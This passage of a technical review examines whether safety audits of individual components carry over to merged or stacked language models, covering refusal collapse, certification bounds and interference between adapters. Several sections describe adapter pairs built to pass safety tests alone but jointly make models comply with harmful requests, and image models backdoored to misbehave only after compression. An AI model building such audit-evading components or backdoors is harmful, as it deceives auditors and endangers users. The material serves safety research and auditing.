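In the first experiment, the merged models kept most of the ability to refuse, but all of them graded harm less accurately than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four levels. In the second, DARE-TIES went from the highest refusal rate of the four methods to the lowest. Its merged model refused 29.2% of the time, close to the original Gemma model's 28.7%, so almost none of the refusal training's effect remained.

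Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the size of the updates. In the first experiment, the refusal update was four to five times larger than the grading update in every layer. This difference in size explains the results for TIES and DARE-TIES well, since both methods favour larger changes. It is a less convincing explanation for plain averaging, which halves both updates. Grading accuracy also stayed low after the researchers matched the amounts of data. The two updates were almost exactly at right angles, so opposing directions were not the cause. This agrees with the previous section's finding that overlap between updates is a poor guide to interference.

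The experiment shows that a merge can lose a safety property that an audit had correctly established for one component. It doesn't show that two components can pass a test their merge fails, because the grading component refused only 0.8% of harmful requests and would have failed a refusal audit. The same caution applies to a result in *LED-Merging* (2025). Adding together the updates of several fine-tuned versions of Llama2-13B produced a harmful compliance rate of 35%, compared with 28.25% for the safety-tuned component alone. With a limit of 30%, the safety-tuned component would pass and the merge would fail, but the other components would also have to pass to show that a merge can fail when all its components pass.

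### Components designed to fail together

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, found pairs of adapters that passed safety tests individually but, when combined, made three different models comply with almost every harmful request on AdvBench.

This shows that the failure can occur in real language models, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary adapters behave this way. The failure required that specific pair of adapters. When Ding paired each one with an unrelated coding adapter instead, the harmful compliance rates were 16.4% and 4.3%, compared with 16.0% for the coding adapter alone.

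### How tests, classifiers and coefficients affect the results

AdvBench is an easy test for current chat models. In Ding's measurements, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B complied with none of AdvBench's requests, but its compliance rate on HarmBench was 11.5% according to HarmBench's own classifier and 31.5% according to Llama Guard 3. A test on which nearly every model scores zero can detect a complete collapse of refusals, but not a moderate weakening. The Llama-2 control so far rules out only a collapse on plain requests, and harder prompts might have revealed differences between the components and the merges.

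Even among harder tests, the choice of test can change which merge an auditor would prefer. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) reports safety scores for merges based on Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are calculated from those results and exclude the paper's own correction. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, a merge made by adding scaled updates scored 88.9% and a plain average scored 87.8%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the plain average did much better, scoring 74.3% against 55.0%.

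All these tests use prompts fixed in advance, and Ma and colleagues found that a model's score on such prompts did not predict how well it withstood attackers who adapted their approach.

The classifiers used to label answers as harmful are another source of uncertainty. Ma and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand and compared their labels with those of two classifiers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.78 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.42 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 also gave harmful compliance rates 10 to 40 percentage points higher. Their main results count an answer as harmful only if both classifiers do. Whether a model meets an audit limit of 20% can therefore depend on which classifier is used and whether both must agree.

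Classifier errors can also create a false trend. Ma and colleagues inspected the answers and traced most of the apparent safety improvement from the mathematics skill in Qwen and Llama to mistakes in scoring requests for copyrighted text. A check for verbatim copying cleared most of those answers. The comparison in *SafeMERGE* (2025) is more robust because Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, a similar classifier from Google, showed the same trends. Agreement on trends is enough to rank merging methods, but an auditor applying a fixed limit also needs the classifiers to agree on the scores themselves.

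Because of these differences, it is risky to take a component's score from one paper and a merge's score from another. Ma et al. and Ding both tested Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench with the same two classifiers. Ma et al. report 20%, counting only responses that both classifiers flagged, which should give a lower figure than either classifier alone. Ding reports 11.5% with HarmBench's classifier alone. The studies may have used different subsets of the requests or different generation settings. The 8.5-point gap is slightly larger than the rise that the general instruction adapter produced in Qwen.

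The coefficients and the merging method can change whether a merged model is safe, even when the components stay the same. The safety adapter described earlier made little difference at most weights but nearly eliminated harmful answers at one. Song and Zheng note that coefficients can also be negative, and that subtracting a safety update from a safety-tuned model can undo its safety training. The merge then includes the audited component but reverses its effect.

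How much the merging method matters varies between studies. When Ma and colleagues added a single skill, four methods gave harmful compliance rates within 3.5 percentage points of one another. In *LED-Merging*, replacing simple addition with a safety-aware method cut the rate from 35% to 4%. This difference is plausible because a merge with only one update has no conflicts between updates to resolve, so experiments with one added skill may understate how much the method matters when users combine several components.

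### How often do ordinary merges fail?

The published results are not yet enough to estimate how often ordinary merges fail a stated safety test when all their components pass it. The studies above cover few combinations of components, and the researchers usually chose or trained the components themselves.

For example, if the ten Llama-2 merges of one model size were an independent random sample of ordinary merges, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, even with no failures in the sample. A 26% rate would produce ten passes in a row about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 merges without a failure. The ten merges are not in fact independent, because they reuse five components, each of which appears in four merges.

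The samples are also unlikely to be representative. *MergeBench* (2025) includes safety among its five task categories, but it uses specialised models built for the benchmark and tasks chosen to keep those models compatible. It leaves out long-context training, for example, because this often changes the architecture in ways that prevent merging. These choices allow a fair comparison of methods, but users who download whatever is available don't follow them. Researchers who propose a safer merging method also have a reason to choose examples where ordinary merging does badly, while developers who publish a merge have usually discarded the attempts that went wrong. These biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

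A better estimate would start from a random sample of merges that people use and whose recipes are known. Researchers would test each merge and all its components with the same prompts and classifier. They would also fix the pass limit beforehand, because a rise from 20% to 28%, like the one from the instruction adapter, is a failure under a 25% limit but not a 30% limit. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* sampled random combinations of publicly available models and offers a template for part of this design. Researchers would need to report results separately for merges of lightly tuned relatives and merges of heavily modified models, since one average could hide a large difference between them.

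## Can the distance between weights limit how much behaviour changes?

Testing one merge recipe reveals little about the next. A limit calculated from the weights would also cover untested recipes, and the obvious starting point is the distance between two models, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. For the two small matrices in the averaging example, this distance is about 4.9. The norm of an update is the distance it moves the weights. A merged model close enough to an audited one should make the same decisions, but someone has to establish how close that is.

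### The margin bound

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a bound that answers this for a single input. Suppose the audited model chooses output t with a margin of γ over the next output. Let L be the Lipschitz constant for this input, so that changing the weights by Δ moves the whole list of output scores by at most L‖Δ‖. The proof has three steps:

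1. Suppose the change makes the model choose output w instead. The score of t was ahead of the score of w by at least γ and has now fallen behind, so the movements of the two scores add up to at least γ.
2. The two scores are part of the full list of outputs, so the squares of their movements add up to at most (L‖Δ‖)².
3. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most R² can themselves add up to at most √2·R, which happens when they are equal.

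A change that flips the decision must therefore satisfy

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

and any change with a norm below γ/(√2·L) leaves the decision as it was. With a margin of 4 and L = 10, this safe radius is 4/14.14, or about 0.28.

Two adapters that each have a norm of 0.15 are both well inside the radius when used alone. If they move the weights in the same direction, their sum has a norm of 0.30, which is outside the radius. The decision won't necessarily flip, but the bound no longer rules it out. The sum stays inside the radius if the angle between the two updates is more than about 39 degrees. Their average has a norm of at most 0.15 at any angle, so it always stays inside. Anyone who has both adapters can calculate the norm of the sum exactly, with far less computation than running the model.

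A language model makes one decision per token, so the radius for a 50-token refusal is the smallest radius among its 50 decisions. If 49 tokens have a margin of 4 and one has a margin of 0.04, the radius for the whole refusal is 0.0028 instead of 0.28, assuming the same L throughout. The bound also counts any change of wording as a failure, although a differently worded refusal would be just as safe. An auditor could check only the opening words, but would then have no guarantee about the rest of the answer.

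### Finding the Lipschitz constant

The bound requires a value of L that holds for every weight setting between the old model and the new one. A value measured at one point can be badly wrong. In the earlier product example, the risk score is u·v, a score of 1 is unsafe and the base model is (0, 0). At the base, a tiny change in either weight leaves the score at zero, so the measured L is 0 and the safe radius appears infinite. Yet the model (1, 1), at a distance of only 1.41, is unsafe. The slope of u·v at a distance r from the base is r, so the correct L for a ball of radius r is r, and the score can rise by at most r × r. The bound therefore guarantees safety only for distances below 1.

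In their experiments on large networks, Evans and Tanner estimated L at a single point. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, to contain a backdoor that pruning would activate, and estimated how fast its outputs for one image change as the weights move. Their method starts from a random direction and repeatedly adjusts it towards the one in which the outputs change fastest. The estimate of L was about 564 and the margin was 2.55, which gives a safe radius of about 0.0032.

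Pruning the smallest 10% of the weights moved the model by 0.0020, which is inside the radius, and didn't change the decision. The decision first changed at 17% pruning, when the weights had moved by 0.0914, about 29 times the radius. Evans and Tanner call the resulting limit on pruning provable under their assumptions, but one of those assumptions is that the estimate of L is valid throughout the neighbourhood. The estimate can be too low even at the starting point, because the method approaches the steepest slope from below. The experiment is consistent with the formula for this image, but it isn't a certificate.

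Proven values of L do exist. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on how much the margin can change when every weight in one layer changes by up to ε. The limit is ε times the size of the layer's input, times a norm for each later layer. Because the norms multiply, ten later layers with a norm of 5 each would raise the limit by a factor of nearly 10 million. Evans and Tanner call such bounds pessimistic. The proof also covers only networks that pass data through a simple chain of layers, which excludes the attention layers of language models.

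An auditor of a large model therefore has to choose between a proven L that is probably too large to be useful and an estimated L, which gives no guarantee. A better formula would still leave some of the gap between the safe radius and the distance that pruning covered, because some changes of nearly the minimum size are damaging. Under stricter assumptions, Evans and Tanner derive the exact size of the smallest damaging change to a single layer. In a small five-layer network, the smallest change to the fourth layer that could flip one decision had a norm of 0.104, and training that layer towards the wrong answer produced a flip at 0.110. Pruning probably went so much further because it moved the weights in a less damaging direction.

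Single-layer figures are also too high for merging, which usually changes every layer. Evans and Tanner prove that allowing changes in more layers can never raise the minimum total change needed. In a ten-layer network, spreading the change over more layers lowered that minimum.

Evans and Tanner also applied both approaches to Microsoft's language model Phi-2, to see how far they could compress its matrices without changing its outputs on a set of test inputs. The full matrices have rank 2,560. The margin bound allowed compression to about rank 2,100, and a local approximation of the exact formula suggested about 1,900. They recommend the approximation for measuring sensitivity, not as a formal certificate.

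### Certificates for a whole region

Suppose that an auditor did have a sound proof that a property holds for every weight setting within a distance r of the base model. This is a region certificate, and it would cover merges that don't exist yet. Take k updates, d₁ to d_k, each with a norm of at most r, and average them with coefficients that are non-negative and add up to one. The norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the norms, so

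$$\lVert a_1d_1+\dots+a_kd_k\rVert \le a_1\lVert d_1\rVert+\dots+a_k\lVert d_k\rVert \le (a_1+\dots+a_k)\,r = r$$

Every weighted average of models inside the ball is therefore inside it too, for any number of models and any non-negative coefficients. The proof fails if a coefficient is negative. For example, the coefficients of the merge 2d₁ − d₂ add up to one, but its norm can be as large as 3r.

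By the same inequality, if k adapters each have a norm of at most r, their sum at full strength has a norm of at most k·r. The sum reaches this limit if every adapter has norm r and they all point the same way. The certificate must then cover a radius of k·r, or each adapter must stay within r/k. With a certified radius of 0.28, four stacked adapters could have a norm of at most 0.07 each. Orthogonal adapters would need a certified radius of only √k·r, which is one reason for interest in them.

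With a region certificate, an adapter's auditor would not need to know which other adapters a user will add. The base model's auditor does the difficult work once, and each adapter's developer only has to report a norm. Users need to know how many adapters they are stacking, but nobody has to test their combination. This differs from verdict transfer because the proof covers every weight setting in the ball, not only the audited ones.

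The certificate could cover only a model's decisions on a list of dangerous requests, so that useful adapters could still change other behaviour, such as its answers about programming. But its radius has to be at least as large as the norms of the adapters people want to use, and nobody knows how to prove such a certificate for a large language model.

### Comparing two networks over many inputs

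The margin bound covers many possible models on one input, whereas differential verification proves a limit on how much the outputs of two specific networks differ across all inputs in a stated region. An auditor could use it to compare a merged model with an audited component. If no output score differs by more than δ in that region, the merged model keeps every decision the component makes there with a margin above 2δ.

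Analysing the two networks separately gives only a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. Suppose the first network multiplies its input x by 2, replaces negative results with zero (ReLU) and multiplies by 3. The second does the same with 2.1 and 3.1 in place of 2 and 3. For x between −1 and 1, the first network's output lies between 0 and 6 and the second's between 0 and 6.51. From these ranges alone, the second output minus the first could be anything from −6 to 6.51.

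A differential verifier follows the difference through the layers. After the first multiplication, the two values differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size, and ReLU cannot increase the difference. If h and h′ are the values after ReLU, and V and V′ are the next weights, then

$$V'h' - Vh = V'(h'-h) + (V'-V)\,h$$

Here h lies between 0 and 2, so the final difference lies between 3.1 × (−0.1) = −0.31 and 3.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.51. The true range is 0 to 0.51, so the upper limit is exact and the lower limit is much closer than before.

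Brandon Paulsen, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang built a tool called ReluDiff on this idea in 2020. Where the first limit is too loose, the tool divides the input region into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation. NeuroDiff, a successor from the same year, uses tighter limits on how differences pass through ReLU. The developers tested both tools mainly by comparing networks with copies whose weights had been rounded. The networks included controllers for avoiding aircraft collisions and classifiers for handwritten digits. The largest had a few thousand internal units and a few million weights, so a language model with 7 billion weights is more than a thousand times larger.

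Differential verification faces other obstacles besides size. Fine-tuning usually changes a model more than rounding does, and larger differences are harder to keep within useful limits. The input region is also hard to define for text. For images, it can be every slightly altered version of a given image, but the set of dangerous requests has no such simple numerical boundary. Differential verification also needs the merged weights, so the auditor would have to repeat it for every new recipe.

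### Safety basins

Proofs cover only small weight changes, but language models often tolerate much larger ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of several chat models in random directions and tested safety, mathematics, general knowledge and coding at each step. Scores barely changed over a wide range, which they call a basin, and then collapsed.

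For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on AdvBench stayed at 100% until the typical change to each weight exceeded 0.001, which over 7 billion weights adds up to a distance of more than 80. Coding was less stable, and its score fell from 88% to 80% at a change of 0.003 per weight and to zero at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins, the ranges of weight change over which a score holds steady. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Basins also varied between developers' models. Mistral's safety basin was much narrower than its basin for general ability.

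Performance stays flat over this range partly because these tests count only whether an answer passes. A model can lose some of its margin without changing any verdict, and when Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities of answers instead, performance declined smoothly. The flat range also includes cases where the wording changes but the verdict doesn't. With noise added to its weights, Qwen2.5-7B worded its refusal to help hack a government database in several different ways. Under the margin bound, these would count as changed decisions, although every version was a refusal.

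Chen and colleagues then used an optimiser to find the direction of weight change that did the most damage. All the models lost all the tested abilities at the smallest step in that direction. The weights can therefore move a long way in most directions without harm, but a few directions are harmful almost immediately.

### What the smoothing guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem that limits the damage in every direction, including the worst. Let S(θ) be any score between 0 and 1 for a model with weights θ. Let S̄(θ) be the average score after adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Then for any original weights θ₀ and new weights θ′,

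$$\bar S(\theta') \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(\theta_0)\big) - \frac{\lVert\theta'-\theta_0\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is the standard bound from randomized smoothing, a method that other researchers developed to protect classifiers against altered inputs. Chen and colleagues credit that work and claim novelty for applying the bound to the weights of language models.

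The theorem needs no Lipschitz constant for the network, which removes the main difficulty with the margin bound. But it covers only the average over noisy copies of the merged model, so the model without noise could fail even if nearly all the noisy copies pass. A developer could release a noisy copy instead. Chen and colleagues give a second theorem that one copy will probably score close to the average, but it assumes that the score has a Lipschitz constant. A score built from pass-or-fail answers can jump when the weights change slightly, and then no finite constant exists.

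The guaranteed distance is also very short. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B has an average safety score of at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, the guarantee falls from 0.9 to 0.5 at a distance of 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.004. By their calculation, the noise typically moves the model a distance of about 251, or about 260 if all 7.6 billion weights are counted. An appendix gives σ as 0.03 instead, which would raise the guaranteed distance only to 0.04. A higher starting score would also add little, since at σ = 0.003 the guarantee for an average of 0.9999 would still fall to 0.5 at a distance of 0.011.

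The two distances are so far apart because random noise spreads over billions of directions. Its total length is large, but it typically moves the model by only 0.003 along any single direction. Suppose a model becomes unsafe as soon as its weights move more than 0.0038 in one particular direction. Noise crosses that threshold in 10% of cases, so the average score is 0.9. After a shift of 0.0038 in that direction, noise crosses it in half of all cases. This model meets the theorem's limit exactly, so no proof from the same information could guarantee more.

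The table compares the guaranteed distance with changes that Chen and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B. Alpaca is a set of general instructions.

| Change to the weights | Distance | Multiple of the 0.0038 guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 65 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 820 |
| Difference from the version without chat training | 25.98 | 6,800 |
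| Difference from the official long-context version | 152.06 | 40,000 |
| Typical random noise with σ = 0.003 | 251 | 65,000 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, whose size they list as 0.01. At that distance, a starting average of 0.9 guarantees a score of only 0.02. They also state that all common fine-tuning stays within the basin, whose size they give as 251. But one of their own examples, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek's outputs, moved by 359.

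Training can widen the basin, and the guaranteed distance grows in proportion to σ. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 127 million weights while adding noise with σ = 0.01 at every step. After fine-tuning, its loss on the original kind of text was 3.37, compared with 3.49 for a model trained normally. This is a worthwhile improvement, but to guarantee a score of at least 0.5 after the larger Alpaca update in the table, the 7-billion-weight model would have to score 0.9 under noise with σ of about 2.45, roughly 800 times the present value.

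### Do real merges move in harmful directions?

Chen and colleagues reply that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow the worst direction, so it can safely move the weights much further than the theorem guarantees. The same could be true of merging. Their results for the long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B support this, since moving the weights towards that model affected safety much as moving them in a random direction did. The pruned ResNet18's decision also stayed the same well beyond the safe radius. The Llama-2 merges described earlier are also consistent with this reply, since their refusals were preserved.

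Measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can harm a model more than random noise that moves the weights equally far, although they argue that it should do less harm because its purpose is to improve the model. Fine-tuning the normally trained 127-million-weight model on ordinary web text raised its loss on the original text from 3.05 to 4.90 at a distance of about 1.1. Random noise that moved the weights about 250 times as far raised it only to 4.62. (These distances are calculated from the published units.) Training moves the weights in directions chosen to change the model's outputs, so it makes sense that it disturbs existing behaviour more than noise does over the same distance.

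The safe range also depends on the training data. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca than in the long-context direction. Chen and colleagues also compared updates from two sets of programming examples, one with secure code and one with hidden security flaws. General knowledge held up equally well in both directions, but safety failed at a much shorter distance in the direction of the flawed code. A developer might see both as coding updates and expect neither to affect refusals.

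Distance alone can't separate these cases, because any limit loose enough to include the long-context version would also include the one fine-tuned on AdvBench. Fine-tuning on AdvBench moved the weights by only 0.071, but safety collapsed rapidly in that direction. The long-context version was about 2,000 times further away, in a relatively harmless direction.

The reply is weakest when someone has designed a component to cause harm, as Ding did with pairs of adapters. Evans and Tanner show that a developer can also prepare a model so that a routine operation triggers the harm, even when the person performing it has no harmful intent. They trained VGG16, another image classifier, to misread images with a small white square in the corner, but only after its final layer was compressed. Before compression, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 10.1% of the marked images. Reducing the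 layer from rank 10 to rank 8 raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on normal images barely changed. A malicious developer who can predict how users will merge a model might be able to prepare it in a similar way, although these experiments did not test merging.

Distance is still worth measuring as a warning sign. Measuring it would have exposed the MergeLock changes, and a component that has moved much further than similar ones deserves a closer look. A small distance is weaker evidence, because even a small change could be harmful in some directions. To learn whether a merge moves the weights in a harmless direction, an auditor has to test the merged model and models along the path to it from an audited model.

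## Do models that lie between two safe models stay safe?

An average of two models lies on the straight line between them. Average accuracy often stays about the same along such lines, but safety can drop in the middle even when the models at both ends are safe. No known theorem rules this out for language models, so an auditor can't assume that an average of two safe models is safe without testing it.

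### Linear mode connectivity

Raising the coefficient t from 0 to 1 traces a path from model A to model B:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B$$

The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this path exceeds a straight line drawn between the two end losses:

$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta(t)) - (1-t)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) - t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\Big]$$

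If model A has a loss of 2.0 and model B has a loss of 2.4, the straight line between their losses is at 2.2 halfway along. If the model made by averaging their weights has a loss of 2.5, the barrier is at least 0.3.

Researchers call two models linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. This is often true of models fine-tuned from the same base, but usually not of models with different starting points. Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023) note in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* that averaging models with different starting points typically produces a model that performs no better than random guessing.

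Reordering one network's units to match the other's can lower the barrier. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues proved a limit for two-layer networks, which Stoica and colleagues restate. With d inputs and h units in the middle layer, the merged model's loss exceeds the original losses by at most an amount proportional to

$$h^{-1/(2d+4)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The limit shrinks as the network gets wider, but very slowly. With 10 inputs the exponent is −1/24, so halving the limit takes a network 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as wide. With 4,096 inputs, as in the adapter example earlier, it takes one 2⁸¹⁹⁶ times as wide.

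Stoica and colleagues prove a tighter limit for networks in which some features are redundant. With 10 inputs and 40% redundancy, the limit is only about 6% tighter, but it drops to zero once half of the features are redundant. It applies to their own method, which can also combine similar features within one model, but not to plain averaging.

Whether two models are connected also depends on the data. Stoica and colleagues examined image classifiers with different tasks. Each had a low loss on its own task and a high loss on the other's, and interpolating between them gave poor results on both. The loss along a path between two models may therefore stay flat on ordinary text but not on dangerous requests.

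### Rare failures on a flat path

The loss is an average, so a model can change a lot on rare inputs even when the barrier is small. Suppose that one text in 10,000 is a dangerous request, and that merging cuts the probability of the first word of the refusal from 99% to 1%. The loss on that word rises from 0.01 to 4.6, but the average loss rises by less than 0.0005. That rise would be too small to see on a graph of the loss along the path, even though the merged model has stopped refusing.

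Measuring the loss only on dangerous requests solves part of the problem. A barrier of 0.01 over 1,000 such requests would still allow the loss on one of them to rise by 10, which is enough to make the refusal almost impossible. That loss could rise further if the loss on other requests fell.

Along the path between two models, one measure can also barely change while another changes a lot. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* blends Gemma-3-12B with its instruction-tuned version. Along this path, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, stayed between 39.8% and 44.3%, while the share of precise formatting and length instructions that the model followed rose from 19.4% to 77.1%. Someone who checked only MMLU-Pro might have concluded that the models were interchangeable.

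### From a base model to its instruction-tuned version

The same paper measures safety for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B as the instruction-tuned model's coefficient varies from 0.1 to 0.9. One test uses ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech, on which a higher score is safer. The other, WMDP, measures hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer.

| Coefficient of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
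|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* concludes that any merge between a base model and its instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". This would follow if safety never fell as the instruction-tuned model's share rose, but averaging weights doesn't guarantee that. In the earlier product example, both components had a risk score of 0, while their average had a score of 1.

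The paper's own results also count against the claim. All nine Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. All nine Gemma merges showed more hazardous knowledge on WMDP than either parent. If an auditor had required a ToxiGen score of at least 60, both Qwen parents would have passed and every merge between them would have failed. A WMDP limit of 57 would likewise have passed both Gemma parents and failed every merge.

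These counterexamples to verdict transfer are stronger than the Mistral merge described earlier, because the pattern holds across the whole path, but they are still weak. The differences are a few points, the paper gives no error bars, and both limits were chosen here to fit the results. The nine merges for each model also share the same two parents, so they aren't independent confirmations.

The paper also argues that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. This partly holds for malicious users, who could also make the merge themselves. But a base model follows instructions badly, and a merge can combine the base model's weaker safeguards with the tuned model's competence. In the paper's main Gemma experiments, which use SLERP, the merge at 0.9 followed 76.2% of instructions, almost as many as the tuned model. In the safety sweep, the merge at 0.9 lost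 about two thirds of the tuned model's improvement on ToxiGen. An ordinary user who downloads such a merge probably expects it to be as safe as the tuned model, so an audit's relevant comparison is with the tuned model.

### A guarantee for merged linear classifiers

*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a merged classifier gives the right answer with a positive margin on every training example of every task. This is a stronger result than low average loss. The paper also derives a merging method, MaLoRA, from the theorem.

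The classifier multiplies an input x by one matrix and outputs the class with the highest score. The merged matrix is the pre-trained matrix plus each adapter multiplied by its own coefficient α.

The main theorem assumes the following:

- Every input is a vector of length 1, and some linear classifier separates all the classes perfectly.
- Every fine-tuning input is at right angles to every other fine-tuning input and to every pre-training input.
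- The input vectors have enough dimensions to make this possible, which means at least one for each fine-tuning example.
- Every class in a task has the same number of examples, and the adapter's rank is at least the number of classes.
- The pre-trained classifier points in the direction with the largest possible margin.
- Training finds each adapter's exact optimum, with a penalty on large adapters that is weak enough for the optimum not to be zero.

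The proof relies mainly on inputs from different tasks being at right angles to each other. An optimal adapter is a combination of its own training inputs, so it returns zero for any input at right angles to all of them. For an input x from task 1, the pre-trained matrix and the other adapters contribute nothing, and the output is α₁B₁A₁x. This is the first adapter's own output multiplied by α₁, so the decision is the same for any positive α₁. It is a case of weight disentanglement, with an interaction term of zero.

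The best coefficient for each adapter is the pre-trained model's margin divided by the adapter's margin. For example, if the pre-trained model has a margin of 2 and two adapters have margins of 4 and 1, their coefficients are 0.5 and 2, and every task ends up with a margin of 2.

Xu and colleagues extend the theory to nearly orthogonal inputs, but they still require the overlap between two fine-tuning inputs of the same task to be below about one divided by the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the limit is 0.001, on a scale where identical inputs have an overlap of 1. Two ordinary requests for medical advice overlap far more than that.

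The guarantee also covers only training examples, as the paper states. A new request at right angles to all the training examples would score zero with every adapter, so a safety adapter would have no effect on it. If the new request overlapped with the training examples of several tasks, several adapters would act on it at once, and the theorem doesn't limit the result.

A deep generative model breaks the assumptions in other ways. An adapter in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, so inputs that start at right angles may not stay at right angles. If they don't, the interaction terms between layers return. Each token the model generates also becomes part of the next input, so one changed word early in an answer can lead to inputs that were not in any training set.

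Xu and colleagues first tested the formula in a setting close to the theory, training adapters only for the final linear layer of four image models. The coefficients it predicted closely matched the best ones found by searching a 50-by-50 grid. They then merged adapters in deeper networks on three sets of image tasks and three of text tasks. On average, MaLoRA kept 93.3% of the separate adapters' accuracy, compared with 92.9% to 93.2% for five other methods. On the worst benchmark, a set of wildlife photographs, it kept only 65.8%.

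To apply the method to these networks, they replaced the smallest margin with the average margin, because the smallest can be negative on real data. This is a reasonable way to choose coefficients, but the theorem's claim about every example, the part that would interest a safety auditor, no longer applies.

### Orthogonality as a substitute for testing

The Gemma merges by Choudhary and colleagues are evidence against skipping tests when two adapters are at right angles to each other. In those merges, though, the right angles were between the weight updates. A stricter requirement is that the adapters' outputs be at right angles for every input.

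*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) enforces this with random masks. At each layer with adapters, the masks let at most one adapter change any given output number, so the adapters' contributions never overlap. The researchers tested the method on SDXL, an image generator, with adapters for 30 different objects and animals. They merged every pair and generated four images per pair, for a total of 1,740 images per method.

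Participants chose which image represented both concepts better. The masks also lower image quality, so the fairest comparison is with masks that delete just as much but may overlap. Participants preferred the orthogonal version in 52.7% of those comparisons, close to chance. They preferred simple addition of the adapters to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality doesn't separate the adapters' meanings, and suggest that some interference improves the images. The study had only five participants and didn't examine language models or safety, but the mathematical point isn't specific to images.

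Suppose one adapter adds (3, 0) to a layer's output and another adds (0, 4), at right angles to the first. If a unit in the next layer switches on when the sum of its inputs exceeds 5, neither adapter activates it alone, but together they do.

Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-LoRA*, try to limit interference by restricting the adapters themselves. They measure interference as the inner product of two adapters' outputs for the same input h, which is zero when the outputs are at right angles. For standard adapters it is

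$$(B_1A_1h)^\top(B_2A_2h) = h^\top A_1^\top B_1^\top B_2A_2h$$

An earlier method, O-LoRA, trains the A matrices to be at right angles but doesn't constrain the B matrices, so the adapters can still interfere. Let A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1), and let both B matrices be the column (10, 0). For the input (1, 1), both adapters output (10, 0), so the interference is 100, and larger B matrices would increase it without limit.

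The restricted adapter fixes the directions that it can read and write. The developer extracts the main directions of the pre-trained matrix, freezes them, and trains only a small square matrix R between them. If R̃ is that matrix after weighting each direction by its importance in the pre-trained matrix, and ψ is the input expressed in the frozen directions, then

$$|\text{interference}| \le \lVert \tilde R_1^\top \tilde R_2\rVert\,\lVert\psi\rVert^2$$

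for every input. Training includes a penalty that pushes the first factor towards zero, and training cannot increase the second.

Rahimi Azghan and colleagues argue that no comparable bound over all inputs exists for standard LoRA. That is true of bounds that use only the A matrices, but anyone with both finished adapters can calculate the norm of (B₁A₁)ᵀB₂A₂, which limits their interference in the same way. In the example, this norm is 100 and the squared length of the input is 2, so the interference can't exceed 200. The restricted adapter's advantage is that its training penalty applies to the whole expression, whereas O-LoRA's penalty applies to only part of it.

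Neither bound would certify a merged model, because each applies to one layer and limits only how much the two adapters' outputs point the same way. In the example with (3, 0) and (0, 4), the interference is zero, yet the second adapter moves the layer's output by 4.

*Latent-LoRA* trained adapters for 15 language tasks in sequence, in two different orders, and measured how far each task's score fell from its peak. Adding up all the adapters without the penalty lowered scores by an average of 30.1 points in one order and 23.4 in the other. With the penalty, the losses were 12.9 and 8.8 points. Only a router that selects adapters for each input brought the loss down to 0.01 points.

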